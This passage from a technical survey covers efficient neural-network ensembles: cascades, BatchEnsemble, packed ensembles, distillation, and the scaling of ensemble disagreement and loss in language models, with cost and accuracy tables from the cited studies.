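With a threshold of 0, every image stops after the first network, and with a threshold of 1, the cascade becomes the full ensemble. Accuracy soon levels off as the threshold rises, so a well-chosen threshold keeps the ensemble's accuracy with much less computation. Wang and colleagues choose the thresholds on held-out images.

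Suppose that the two networks in a cascade need C₁ and C₂ operations, and that the first passes on a share q of the images. Then

expected cost = C₁ + q · C₂

The pair of EfficientNet-B5 networks that matches a B7 uses 20.5 billion operations, or 10.25 billion per network. As a cascade, the pair needs 13.1 billion on average for the same accuracy. If the second network runs on a fraction q of the images, then 13.1 = 10.25 + q · 10.25, so q is about 28%.

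In a longer cascade, each network's cost counts in proportion to the share of images that reach it. The most economical cascade that Wang and colleagues found for B7 accuracy starts with a small B3 and continues with three B5 networks. The B3 settles 67.3% of the images. Of all images, 32.7% reach the first B5, 11.1% the second and 5.5% the third. A B3 needs 1.8 billion operations and a B5 needs 10.3 billion, so the average is

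1.8 + 10.3 · (0.327 + 0.111 + 0.055) = 6.9 billion

This is less than a fifth of the B7's 37 billion operations. Cascades also reduce computation for smaller networks, where full ensembles do not. A cascade of two B2 networks matches a B3 while using an average of 1.3 billion operations, compared with the B3's 1.8 billion.

These results concern accuracy, and the log-likelihood may benefit less. If the first network is confidently wrong, the cascade stops there and never averages in the other networks' predictions. Suppose the first network gives the correct class a probability of 0.01 and the second gives it 0.50. Averaging the two probabilities gives an NLL of 1.37 on that image, while stopping at the first network gives 4.61. In a two-class problem both predictions are wrong, so the accuracy is the same. Someone who needs good probabilities should therefore choose the threshold by held-out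 log-likelihood.

### Memory, delay and batches

A cascade reduces only the average computation per input. All its members still have to be trained and stored. A difficult image can also take longer than in an ordinary ensemble, because it passes through two networks in sequence, whereas the members of an ordinary ensemble can run in parallel.

Wang and colleagues also searched for cascades with a limit on worst-case computation, which is the total for an image that goes through every network. The figures are in billions of operations.

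| Accuracy to match | Single network | Cascade, average | Cascade, worst case | Limited cascade, average | Limited cascade, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B5 | 10.3 | 3.4 | 14.2 | 3.6 | 9.8 |
| EfficientNet-B6 | 19.1 | 4.1 | 25.9 | 4.2 | 15.0 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 37 | 6.9 | 32.6 | – | – |

Limiting a cascade's worst-case computation hardly raises its average computation. The B7 cascade needed no limit because even its worst case takes less computation than a B7.

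Cascades can also use graphics processors inefficiently, because these processors work fastest on many images at once and a batch shrinks when some images stop early. Wang and colleagues consider cascades best suited to offline work, where the first network can process a whole video collection before the second processes the uncertain frames in full batches. Devices that handle one image at a time, such as phone cameras, don't have this problem.

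A "self-cascade" needs only one training run and one set of weights. It runs a network at its normal image resolution, then reruns it at a higher resolution on images with uncertain predictions. A B6 used this way matches the accuracy of a B7 and averages 22.8 billion operations per image. But operations grow roughly with the number of pixels, so an image that needs both passes takes about 44 billion, more than the B7.

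### A window for decisions about uncertainty

The confidence rule sends the most uncertain images to the second network first, which is a poor choice when the aim is to decide which predictions to trust. For example, a classifier that can abstain may need to maximize its coverage, the share of images it accepts, while keeping its error rate on those images at 5%. It will reject most of the highly uncertain images anyway, so the second pass is most useful for images near the boundary between accepting and rejecting.

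Xia and Bouganis (2023), in *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation*, therefore run the second member only on images within a window around that boundary:

1. Run the first member on held-out images and calculate an uncertainty score for each, such as the highest class probability with its sign reversed.
2. Find the score τ at which the classifier meets its target, for example an error rate of 5% on accepted images.
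3. Set the window to include the 10% of images just below τ and the 10% just above it.
4. On a new image, run the first member. If the score is outside the window, keep that member's prediction and score.
5. If the score is inside the window, run the second member, average the probabilities and recalculate the score.
6. Accept or reject the image with a new boundary, which comes from running the finished cascade on the held-out images. The old boundary no longer fits, because some scores now come from one member and others from two.

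The second member runs on about 20% of familiar images, so the average cost is 1.2 passes. Xia and Bouganis measured the results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet:

| Method | Coverage at 5% error | Error at 80% coverage | Operations (billions) | Average delay on a CPU | Images per second on a GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 54.2% | 12.9% | 4.09 | 39.7 ms | 826 |
| Two networks, both always run | 57.5% | 11.7% | 8.18 | 84.2 ms | 439 |
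| Window cascade of two networks | 57.0% | 11.9% | 4.91 | 50.6 ms | 687 |

The cascade achieved 85% of the ensemble's gain in coverage with 20% more operations than one network. Its average delay rose by 27%, slightly more than the increase in operations. A confidence rule would have been less efficient here, because the single network accepts about 54% of the images and the rule would have to pass the other 46% on before it reached the boundary.

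A window cascade of two EfficientNet-B2 networks had about the same coverage at 5% error as a single, larger B4 network, with less than 30% of the operations. The window rule also works for MSDNet, a single network with classifiers at several depths, so there is no second set of weights to store.

The cascade behaves like its first member away from the chosen error rate, so a user who changes the target has to set a new window. Unfamiliar inputs can also slow the cascade down. Xia and Bouganis tested the detection of unfamiliar images on a mixture in which half the images came from classes outside ImageNet, and many of these fell inside a window set on familiar images. If 20% of familiar images and 50% of unfamiliar ones fall inside the window, for instance, the second member runs on 35% of the mixture. Xia and Bouganis corrected this by setting the window from the scores of the incoming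 images, which requires no labels. The adjusted cascades matched or beat single networks that used similar amounts of computation in every detection test.

Adding a second member reliably improved the detection of new classes in these experiments, while making a single network larger did not. Abe and colleagues found that a larger network can replace an ensemble, but they studied predictions on shifted images of known classes.

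If a cascade stops after one member, it cannot measure disagreement on that image. Xia and Bouganis use only scores that a single network can compute. A user who needs the variance between members or the mutual information has to run at least two members on every input.

### Cascades that stop when models agree

*Agreement-Based Cascading for Efficient Inference* (Kolawole, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) arranges existing models in tiers from small to large and uses agreement within a tier to determine whether to stop there. All models in the lowest tier vote on an input, and if a large enough share agree, the cascade returns their answer. Otherwise the input goes to the next tier. If the models' scores are available, the average score of the winning answer can replace the share of votes.

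Let the lower tier have k models, each with a cost of γ relative to the one large model above it, and let q be the share of inputs passed on. Relative to always using the large model, the expected cost is

k^(1 − ρ) · γ + q

where ρ is 0 if the small models run in sequence and 1 if they run in parallel at no extra cost. With three small models in sequence and 30% of inputs passed on, the cost is 0.36 when each small model is 50 times cheaper than the large one, but 0.90 when it is only five times cheaper. If all the models are the same size, it is 3.3. Agreement is therefore a poor rule for an ordinary deep ensemble, whose members are equally expensive, because at least two have to run before there is anything to compare.

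The savings that Kolawole and colleagues report need a correction. Their average operation counts match what you get by multiplying each tier's operations by the share of inputs that *stop* there, which leaves out the lower tiers those inputs passed through first. The last column adds the operations from those lower tiers, using the same published figures, in billions of operations.

| Task | Share settled by the first tier | Largest model | Cascade, as published | Cascade, with earlier tiers |
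|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73% | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| ImageNet | 52% | 4.3 | 3.1 | 4.8 |
| Film reviews | 93% | 16.8 | 6.3 | 6.6 |
| Financial tweets | 65% | 24.2 | 13.0 | 15.3 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 71% | 66.7 | 32.5 | 38.1 |

The saving remains large on four tasks. On ImageNet, the cascade needs more operations than the largest model because its first tier already takes half as much computation as its last. Both columns also seem to count each tier as one pass, as if running its models in parallel added no computation.

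The case for a cascade is stronger where model prices differ more. In September 2024, one language model provider charged a total of $0.58 per million tokens for three small models and $5.00 for its largest. A question that reached the top of the three-tier cascade cost $8.16 per million tokens, but most questions stopped earlier. In most of the image and text tests, the cascade was also one or two points more accurate than the single models it replaced.

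When all models in a tier make the same error, the cascade still accepts their answer. Kolawole and colleagues limit this risk by choosing the voting threshold on about 100 labelled examples, so that models rarely agree on a wrong answer. But 100 examples give only a rough estimate of how often they do. Even if the models never agree on a wrong answer in that sample, the true rate could be almost 3%.

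### BatchEnsemble

Cascades leave the storage of an ensemble unchanged. Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, reduce it by letting all members share one weight matrix W in each layer. Member i adds two vectors, rᵢ with one number per input of the layer and sᵢ with one number per output. Its weights are

Wᵢ = W ∘ (rᵢ sᵢᵀ)

where ∘ multiplies matching entries. The product rᵢ sᵢᵀ is a matrix of rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of the same row. The entry in row a and column b of W is therefore multiplied by entry a of rᵢ and entry b of sᵢ.

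A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so four separate members need 4 million. A BatchEnsemble of four stores one million shared weights plus 4 × (1,000 + 1,000) numbers for the members' vectors, or 1.008 million in total. For a whole ResNet-32, Wen and colleagues report 10% more parameters than a single network, whereas three more separate networks would add 300%.

A program can compute each member's layer without building the matrix Wᵢ, by multiplying the layer's inputs by rᵢ, applying the shared matrix W and multiplying the outputs by sᵢ. To get predictions from all members at once, it repeats each batch of images M times and gives each copy a different member's vectors. This still takes about M times as many operations as running one network, but a graphics processor with spare capacity can process the larger batch in much less than M times the time. With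 four members, Wen and colleagues measured a threefold speed-up over running separate networks.

BatchEnsemble's accuracy falls between that of a single network and that of a full ensemble of four. On CIFAR-10, the single network reached 95.3%, BatchEnsemble 95.9% and the full ensemble 96.3%. On CIFAR-100, they reached 78.3%, 80.3% and 81.0%. BatchEnsemble trained for 50% more epochs than the single network because each member received only part of every batch, and it is unclear how much of the gain came from the longer training. The benefit for machine translation was tiny. Perplexity on English to German fell from 4.30 to 4.26, a difference of less than 0.01 nats per token, and translation quality did not improve.

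### The 2026 test of BatchEnsemble

Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) compared BatchEnsemble with full ensembles more directly in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for 75 epochs, used four members or four dropout passes, and averaged results over five seeds. They tested the networks on images at the most severe level of corruption and tested out-of-distribution detection on photographs of house numbers.

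| | One network | Dropout sampling | BatchEnsemble | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.1% | 93.6% | 93.8% | 95.2% |
| NLL | 0.237 | 0.210 | 0.230 | 0.152 |
| Gap between confidence and accuracy | 3.4 points | 2.1 points | 3.2 points | 0.7 points |
| NLL, corrupted images | 2.55 | 2.05 | 2.36 | 1.68 |
| AUROC, house numbers | 89.3% | 88.4% | 88.8% | 92.4% |
| Mutual information, CIFAR-10 | – | 0.022 | 0.002 | 0.037 |
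| Parameters (millions) | 11.17 | 11.17 | 11.22 | 44.71 |
| Training time | 15 min | 18 min | 61 min | 75 min |

BatchEnsemble achieved only 8% of the deep ensemble's gain in NLL on clean images. Its accuracy, calibration and detection were close to those of one network, and its members hardly disagreed even on images of house numbers. Training it took four times as long as training one network, because every member processed every image. Dropout sampling had a better NLL and needed much less training.

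In a further test on handwritten digits, the members of a small BatchEnsemble almost always predicted the same class, and their weights pointed in nearly the same direction. Zamyatin and colleagues connect this to the fact that a BatchEnsemble can reach only a vanishingly small part of the weights available to separate networks. By itself, this restriction is weak evidence, since a small set of weights can still produce functions that differ widely.

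### Shared-weight ensembles that did better

Thuy and Benoit came to a much more favourable conclusion. They trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network with 80,865 parameters, to recognise five kinds of truck part in computer-generated images. The times and storage are relative to those of one network.

| Method | Accuracy | NLL | Training time | Prediction time | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
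| One network | 97.7% | 0.105 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deep ensemble, M = 8 | 98.5% | 0.044 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| BatchEnsemble, M = 8 | 98.7% | 0.050 | 1.85 | about 1.5 | about 1.1 |
| Snapshot ensemble, M = 8 | 97.2% | 0.105 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Multi-input multi-output, M = 3 | 96.6% | 0.106 | 1.5 | about 1.15 | about 1 |

Here BatchEnsemble achieved 89% of the deep ensemble's improvement in NLL, and its members disagreed more on unfamiliar parts than on familiar ones. A multi-input multi-output network takes M images at once and has M output layers, each of which learns to classify one of the images. At test time it receives the same image M times and averages the M outputs. It did worse than a single network on familiar parts. The snapshot ensemble was also less accurate than a single network on those parts. Its snapshots all came from one training run of ordinary length, much shorter than the runs that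 produced the high scores for snapshot ensembles on CIFAR.

The two studies probably differ in training time because their networks differ in size. LeNet-5 is so small that it leaves most of a graphics processor idle, so processing eight copies of a batch takes little extra time. ResNet-18 uses more of the processor, so the extra copies slow training more.

The difference in disagreement is harder to explain. *Embedded Ensembles* offers one possibility, the starting values of the vectors. In that study, Velikanov, Kail and colleagues (2022), in *Embedded Ensembles*, analyse very wide networks whose members share most weights and differ only in such scaling factors. Suppose that the factors apply only to the last hidden layer and have mean m and variance v. Before training, the outputs of two members then have a correlation of

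m² / (m² + v)

If the factors are equally likely to be +1 or −1, the mean and the correlation are both 0. Velikanov and colleagues prove that in the infinite-width limit, members with zero-mean factors in the last layer also train independently. If the mean is not zero, the members influence one another and can end up as slight variations on one model.

Networks of ordinary width behaved similarly in their experiments on CIFAR-100. They drew the factors from a Gaussian with mean p and variance 1 − p². When p was 0.55 or below, the members differed and averaging them helped considerably, but when p was 0.65 or above, they acted like one model. Zamyatin and colleagues used a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which gives a correlation of 0.8 and corresponds to p = 0.89, well above 0.65. The starting values may therefore have contributed to the poor result, though nobody has repeated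 the 2026 test with zero-mean factors. The starting values cannot be the whole explanation, because Zamyatin and colleagues took them from the original implementation of BatchEnsemble. They suggest scale as an explanation, since Wen and colleagues used wider networks and trained them for several times as long.

Members that share weights compete for those weights, even when their starting values are independent. In the CIFAR-100 experiments, accuracy peaked at seven members and then fell, whereas separate networks would have kept improving. Wider networks could support more members. With the best number of members, a BatchEnsemble was slightly more accurate than separate networks with the same total number of parameters.

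Velikanov and colleagues also tried varying only the last hidden layer. The rest of the network then runs once for all members, so 50 members add only about 10% to the computation time. Accuracy rose by about 2 points at the best number of members, compared with about 5 points when every layer had its own factors.

*TabM* (2024) applies parameter-efficient ensembling to tabular data and compares the result with other neural networks and boosted decision trees. Networks for tabular data are usually small, so running several members takes less time than running several large image classifiers.

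### Several small networks inside one

*Packed-Ensembles for Efficient Uncertainty Estimation* (2022) describes how to place separate ensemble members inside one network using grouped convolutions. These divide a layer's channels into groups and connect each group only to the matching group in the next layer. Each chain of groups works as its own small network, and all of them run in a single pass.

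Dividing a layer into M groups leaves it with 1/M of its weights. If the network is also made α times as wide, it has about α²/M times as many weights and operations as the original. With α = 2 and M = 4, both totals stay about the same, and each member has half the original width. A packed ensemble is therefore a memory split that runs as one network, so its narrow members don't have to run separately.

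A packed ensemble should help when a single network has more capacity than its task needs, as with a memory split. In Xia and Bouganis's ImageNet comparison, a packed ResNet-50 with α = 3 and M = 4 used 2.3 times as many operations as an ordinary ResNet-50 but had slightly lower coverage at 5% error (53.7% against 54.2%). They suggest that a ResNet-50 has less spare capacity on ImageNet than on smaller datasets such as CIFAR. The packed network was also slower than their window cascade on both the CPU and the GPU.

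### Distillation

Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the predictions of an ensemble. Wen and colleagues trace the idea to Bucila and colleagues, who compressed large ensembles into smaller models in 2006, and to Hinton and colleagues, who distilled ensembles into single neural networks in 2015. After training, the user can discard the ensemble, so prediction requires only the student's storage, computation and time. Training takes more computation than training the ensemble alone, because the student must be trained after the M members.

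The usual target is the ensemble's average prediction. Let p₁ to p_M be the members' probabilities for one input and q the student's. One could instead train the student on every member's prediction in turn and average the losses, but this comes to the same thing:

−(1/M) · [Σ p₁ log q + … + Σ p_M log q] = −Σ p̄ log q

where each sum runs over the classes. The loss depends on the members only through their average p̄, so an ideal student learns the average and nothing about the disagreement. Two members that give a class 0.4 and 0.6 produce the same target as two that give it 0.1 and 0.9.

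A student can keep some of the members' disagreement if it predicts a distribution over probabilities. Xia and Bouganis list this approach, distribution distillation, among the alternatives that use fewer resources than deep ensembles. With two classes, the student could output the two parameters of a Beta distribution, which describes a random number between 0 and 1. If two members predict 0.4 and 0.6, matching the mean and variance of their probabilities gives Beta(12, 12), which is concentrated around 0.5. If they predict 0.1 and 0.9, the result is Beta(0.28, 0.28), which puts most of its weight near 0 and 1.

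Such a student still represents the members' disagreement separately for each image, so it cannot reproduce joint predictions like those in the rabbit and duck example.

Either kind of student learns only from the inputs used for distillation. Ensemble members usually fit their training images closely and agree on most of them, so those images give the student few examples of disagreement. The student then has to extrapolate on unfamiliar inputs, where users most want a warning. Held-out or unlabelled images are therefore more informative, and the ensemble can supply their targets without labels.

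### The costs side by side

The table gives each cost relative to one ordinary network. "Longest wait" is the delay for the hardest input. Measured values apply only to the networks the researchers timed.

| Method | Storage | Average computation | Longest wait | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | M | M | 1 in parallel, M in sequence | M |
| Confidence cascade of equal members | M | 1.28 for two B5 networks | M | M |
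| Window cascade, M = 2 | 2 | 1.2 on familiar data | 2 | 2 |
| Agreement-based cascade | all models in all tiers | low only if the first tier is much cheaper | all tiers in sequence | none if the models exist |
| Self-cascade | 1 | 1.2 for a B6 | about 2.3 for a B6 | 1 |
| BatchEnsemble | 1.0 to 1.1 | about M operations | about 1.5 for a LeNet-5 with M = 8 | 1.85 (LeNet-5, M = 8) to 4 (ResNet-18, M = 4) |
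| Factors in the last hidden layer only | about 1 | about 1.1 for M = 50 | about 1.1 | about 1.1 |
| Multi-input multi-output | about 1 | about 1 | about 1.15 | 1.5 |
| Packed ensemble | about α²/M | about α²/M | 1.7 on a CPU with α = 3, M = 4 | one run of the packed network |
| Distilled student of the same size | 1 | 1 | 1 | M + 1 |

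## Ensembles of language models

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it, so it is a classifier with tens of thousands of classes. It is usually trained to minimize the NLL, averaged over tokens. Training one large language model from scratch is so expensive that few people can train five. Researchers have therefore asked when several models use a budget better than one larger model, and how much of their training the members can share.

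### Averaging the log-probabilities of tokens

The two main studies of this subject average the members' log-probabilities, whereas "averaging" has so far meant averaging probabilities. With M members, the ensemble gives token y the probability

p(y) = (1/Z) · [p₁(y) · … · p_M(y)]^(1/M)

where Z is the sum of these geometric means over all possible tokens. Taking logarithms shows that the ensemble's loss equals the members' average loss plus log Z. A geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary mean, so Z is at most 1 and the spread, −log Z, is never negative.

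This spread does not depend on which token comes next. In the earlier two-class example, where two members give one class probabilities of 0.99 and 0.50, the spread is 0.26 whichever class is correct. With averaged probabilities, it was 0.06 if that class was correct and 1.28 if the other was.

### Many small models trained on the same 200 million tokens

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues look for the lowest loss achievable with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computation. They study this because the computation used for pretraining grows about fourfold a year, while the text on the web grows by about 3%. They trained every model on the same 200 million tokens of web text and tested it on another 4 million.

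With the customary weight decay of 0.1, models overfitted when they repeated the text too often or had too many parameters, and 1.4 billion parameters did worse than 600 million. Raising the weight decay to as much as 3.2 solved this. The loss then fell steadily with size, following

loss = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is the number of parameters in billions. By this fit, no single model trained in this way can get below 3.43, however large it is.

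The best model with 300 million parameters had a loss of 3.57. Kim and colleagues trained more such models from different seeds and averaged their outputs. As the number of members M grew, the loss approached an estimated asymptote of 3.34, with the gap shrinking roughly as 1/M. Three members were enough to beat the estimated limit for a single model, which was 3.43. The ensemble's asymptote is 0.09 below that limit, which multiplies the probability of the correct token by about 1.09 on a typical token.

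Kim and colleagues then tuned the members to improve the ensemble rather than their individual scores. The best settings doubled the number of passes through the text, from 16 to 32, and halved the weight decay. One such member has a loss of 3.71, clearly worse than 3.57, but the ensemble's asymptote falls to 3.27. The table uses the 1/M law to estimate the losses for ensemble sizes between one member and the asymptote. The first entry in the last column is measured, and the rest come from the formula for single models.

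| M | Members tuned individually | Members tuned for the ensemble | One model with the same total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.57 | 3.71 | 3.57 |
| 2 | 3.46 | 3.49 | 3.51 |
| 3 | 3.42 | 3.42 | 3.49 |
| 4 | 3.40 | 3.38 | 3.47 |
| 8 | 3.37 | 3.33 | 3.45 |
| No limit | 3.34 | 3.27 | 3.43 |

With ensemble-tuned members, the measured loss was about 3.37 for four members and 3.32 for eight, close to the calculated values. The two kinds of tuning break even at three members, so the usual tuning is better for an ensemble of two. Fredsgaard and Schmidt also found that ensembles do better with weaker weight decay, but the benefit is much larger here.

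The members must be large enough. Ensembles of 150-million-parameter models level off at a loss above 3.43, so a large enough single model would beat any number of them. If both the number of members and their size grow without limit, the estimated loss is 3.17. Kim and colleagues calculate that the usual recipe would need about five times as much text to match that. It would need 3.75 times as much to match the best ensemble they trained, which had five models of 1.4 billion parameters.

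All these limits are extrapolations. Repeating the single-model fit with three different seeds changed its asymptote by at most 0.02, and a curve fitted to the first four ensemble sizes was almost the same as one fitted to sizes up to eight. The difference between 3.34 and 3.43 is therefore probably real. The figure of 3.17 is less certain because it comes from a curve fitted to estimated asymptotes. Kim and colleagues advise treating the asymptotes as rough.

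They also found that varying only the initial weights or only the order of the data between members gave most of the benefit of ensembling. Training ten models jointly, as parts of one large model, was only 0.02 better than training one model, which suggests that the members have to learn independently.

The gain also appeared on multiple-choice questions about science and everyday physics. The table gives the average percent accuracy on three benchmarks for members tuned for the ensemble. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.7 points.

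| M | 150 million parameters each | 300 million | 600 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.2 | 58.5 | 59.1 | 58.9 |
| 2 | 57.5 | 60.4 | 61.1 | 62.6 |
| 3 | 58.4 | 61.8 | 62.0 | 63.7 |
| 4 | 59.1 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 64.4 |
| 5 | 59.4 | 63.0 | 63.5 | 64.4 |

A single 1.4-billion-parameter model, tuned for its own score, reached 60.7%. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models did slightly better with fewer total parameters, although the difference is close to the margin of error.

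### Putting the gain into one model

Kim and colleagues also distilled an ensemble of eight into one model of 300 million parameters. Instead of copying the ensemble's averaged probabilities, the student learns from text that the members write:

1. Train the eight members on the 200 million real tokens.
2. Generate about 10 billion tokens of text from them, without a prompt. Sampling from the members individually worked better than sampling from their average.
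3. Train a new model from scratch on a mixture of one part real text to nine parts generated text.

The student's loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best ordinary model of the same size. The student therefore kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement and also beat the estimated limit of 3.43 for a single model trained only on the real text.

Some of that improvement does not require an ensemble. Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure with a single 300-million-parameter teacher, which had a loss of 3.71, and its student reached 3.43. One teacher therefore provides two thirds of the advantage that the student distilled from the ensemble had over the best ordinary model. The procedure does require real text, because a student trained only on generated text had a loss of 4.07.

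The student takes little compute to run, but training takes much longer. The eight members process about 54 billion tokens in total, counting repetitions, and the student processes another 33 billion, compared with 3.3 billion for the best ordinary model. Distillation therefore takes about 26 times as much training, not counting the computation that generates the text.

When the members start from the same pretrained model, averaging their weights can be even simpler. Kim and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, using up to eight seeds. They then averaged either the models' predictions or their weights, the latter producing a single model. The table gives the average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

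| M | Averaged predictions | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.8% | 35.8% |
| 2 | 38.8% | 38.9% |
| 4 | 40.4% | 41.0% |
| 8 | 40.6% | 41.3% |

Four members gave 95% of the gain from eight. Averaging the weights did slightly better than averaging the predictions, and the resulting model takes no more compute to run than one member. With eight members, both methods also beat a single model trained on all 73 billion tokens of the mathematical text, which reached 39.2%.

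Weight averaging fails for models trained from scratch, because separate pretraining runs end in different modes and the point halfway between two modes is usually a bad model. On the science questions, it reduced these models' accuracy almost to chance. Models trained further from the same pretrained model tend to stay in the same mode.

### Disagreement shrinks as models grow

The experiments with 200 million tokens cover a narrow range of model sizes. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo) measures how spread changes across models with under a million to hundreds of billions of parameters.

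Three public families, Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi, provide models that differ only in their seeds. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also trained their own small models, which predict one character at a time. For larger sizes, they paired similar models from different releases, such as Qwen2.5 with Qwen3, whose training differs in more than the seed. Most tests used web pages from August 2026, to reduce the chance that they were in a model's training data.

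Because the models divide text into different tokens, the study measures loss per byte, or roughly per character. It multiplies each spread by M/(M − 1), the same correction as for the variance between members, to estimate the value for an infinitely large ensemble.

In every family, the spread fell with model size N as a power law, N^(−γ), with γ between about 0.08 and 0.20. A model ten times as large therefore has 17% to 37% less spread. The decline was slowest on tokens that are hard to predict. A longer context had little effect on the spread, and neither did more training data after an early phase.

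Andreas Kirsch's *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* offers one explanation of why disagreement between ensemble members shrinks. Kirsch divided 24 image classifiers into groups and treated each group's average as one member. If single networks have variance v, averages of six have variance v/6, so the members disagree less as the groups grow. The overall prediction stays the same because it is still the average of all 24 networks, and the rest of the disagreement is between networks within the same group.

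Kirsch suggests that a wide network may likewise average many internal parts before producing an output. He found that wider networks trained on handwritten digits disagreed less, although their accuracy barely changed. He also recovered some disagreement by splitting large image models into smaller ones. This evidence comes from small networks and image classifiers, and he notes that other explanations are possible.

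Disagreement was lower in Kirsch's wider networks but still useful as a warning. These networks were slightly better at telling pictures of clothing from digits, because disagreement remained higher on the clothing. However, a threshold set for a small model would flag too few inputs if reused for a larger one.

### Errors that disagreement cannot show

Some text is unpredictable even to a perfect model, so part of the loss is irreducible. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues divide the rest into two parts:

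average member's reducible loss = spread + ensemble's reducible loss

One can calculate the spread from the members' predictions. The other part consists of errors that the members share, which one cannot detect from their disagreement.

The table shows the size of the two parts, with losses in nats per byte. The last two columns estimate the result for an ensemble with unlimited members.

| Family and size | M | Average member's loss | Ensemble's loss | Spread | Spread as share of reducible loss |
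|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 14 million | 6 | 0.915 | 0.875 | 0.047 | 8% |
| Pythia, 405 million | 8 | 0.588 | 0.562 | 0.030 | 12% |
| DataDecide, 76 million | 3 | 0.688 | 0.666 | 0.034 | 9% |
| DataDecide, 1.3 billion | 3 | 0.510 | 0.496 | 0.021 | 12% |
| Delphi, 447 million | 3 | 0.665 | 0.644 | 0.031 | 9% |
| Delphi, 9.7 billion | 3 | 0.446 | 0.435 | 0.016 | 14% |

An unlimited ensemble of the largest Delphi models would remove only about 14% of the reducible loss, because the other 86% comes from errors that all the members share. As models grow, these shared errors shrink faster than the disagreement between members, so disagreement accounts for a larger fraction of the reducible loss even though it falls in absolute terms.

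The shares depend on the irreducible loss, which nobody knows. The table uses 0.334, the lowest loss that any tested model achieved on this text, so the true value cannot be higher. If it were 0.26, the visible share for the largest Delphi models would be 9% instead of 14%, and the share would still rise with model size, but more slowly. If the irreducible loss were zero, the share would fall as model size increased.

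Spread among an ensemble's members can indicate where a model is wrong, even when it reflects only a small part of the error. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used a stronger model to estimate each ensemble's error at individual points in the text. For the largest Delphi models, spread accounted for 35% of the variation in that estimated error, while the entropy of a single model's prediction accounted for 12%. Spread also predicted error better than entropy for the largest models in the other public families, but entropy was the better predictor for the small character-level models at every size.

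### When several models beat one larger model

If the reducible loss falls faster with size than the spread does, ensembles should become more competitive as models grow. Let a member have N parameters, and suppose that its loss includes a term a · N^(−α) that shrinks with size. One model with MN parameters then improves on a member by

a · N^(−α) · (1 − M^(−α))

and an ensemble of M members improves on it by

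c · N^(−γ) · (1 − 1/M)

where c · N^(−γ) is the spread of an unlimited ensemble. When α is larger than γ, the first quantity falls faster, so the ensemble wins once N exceeds

N* = [a(1 − M^(−α)) / (c(1 − 1/M))]^(1/(α − γ))

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues prove more generally that, if the power laws continue, the larger of any two ensemble sizes eventually performs better at equal budget. They also prove this for a stricter comparison, in which the larger model may use the same training computation to process more data.

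The predicted sizes are large and very uncertain. For Pythia, a pair should beat one model of twice the size once each member reaches somewhere between 3 trillion and 1,600 trillion parameters. For DataDecide at equal training computation, the range is 20 billion to 750 billion. The predictions are very sensitive to small errors because of the exponent 1/(α − γ). With Pythia's fitted values of α = 0.191 and γ = 0.138, the exponent is about 19, so a 10% error in the ratio inside the brackets changes N* sixfold.

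Most of the measured ensembles still performed worse than the larger model at equal budget, although the gap generally narrowed as the models grew. Ensembles did better on specialised text such as chess games, sheet music in letter notation and computer-checked proofs, where the spread was several times higher and many ensembles outperformed the larger model.

Whether an ensemble beats a single model can depend on the single model's size and training data. Two DataDecide models with 371 million parameters each had a combined loss of 0.559 on web text. A single model twice the size of each member, trained on the same data, had a higher loss of 0.565. Another single model, with 598 million parameters and enough extra data to use the same computation as the pair, matched the pair's loss of 0.559. None of these models had completed its planned training schedule, so these results don't show the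 lowest loss possible with each amount of computation.

These findings are consistent with those of Kim and colleagues, given the difference in the amount of data. With only 200 million tokens, enlarging a 300-million-parameter model can lower its loss by at most 0.14, from 3.57 to 3.43. Adding ensemble members can lower it by 0.23, or by 0.30 if they are tuned for the ensemble. With abundant text, loss keeps falling as the model grows, so enlarging it is usually the better choice.

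Repeating scarce text also makes the members differ more. The 405-million-parameter Pythia models, trained on 300 billion tokens, have a spread of about 0.14 nats per token. The spread for Kim and colleagues' models is 0.23 with ordinary tuning and 0.44 with tuning for the ensemble. The comparison is rough because the test texts and tokens differ, but it agrees with Yang and colleagues' theory that long training on repeated data increases the variance between models.

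Abe and colleagues showed that a single larger image classifier can match an ensemble. A single larger language model appears able to do so only if there is enough data to train it well.

### Members that share part of their training

A cheaper way to make an ensemble is to train one model for a while, copy it, and continue each copy on the remaining data in a different order. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call this late branching. They tested it on character-level models of six sizes, branching after 0.5%, 2.5%, 12.5% and 62.5% of the training. If b is the amount of training before the branch and T the total, the share of the spread lost compared with independent models was approximately

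0.857 · (b/T)^0.445

Branching halfway loses about 63%. The next table applies the formula to an ensemble of five. Branched members were about as good individually as independent ones, so the reduction in loss depends only on the spread that remains. The last column shows how many independent models would give the same reduction under the 1/M law.

| Shared part of training | Spread lost | Training for five members, in full runs | Equivalent number of independent models |
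|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| 25% | 46% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 63% | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 82% | 1.4 | 1.2 |

Two independent models therefore lower the loss more than five models that share the first quarter of their training, and they need half as much total training and fewer than half as many forward passes. Late branching makes more sense when a partly trained model already exists and starting again isn't feasible.

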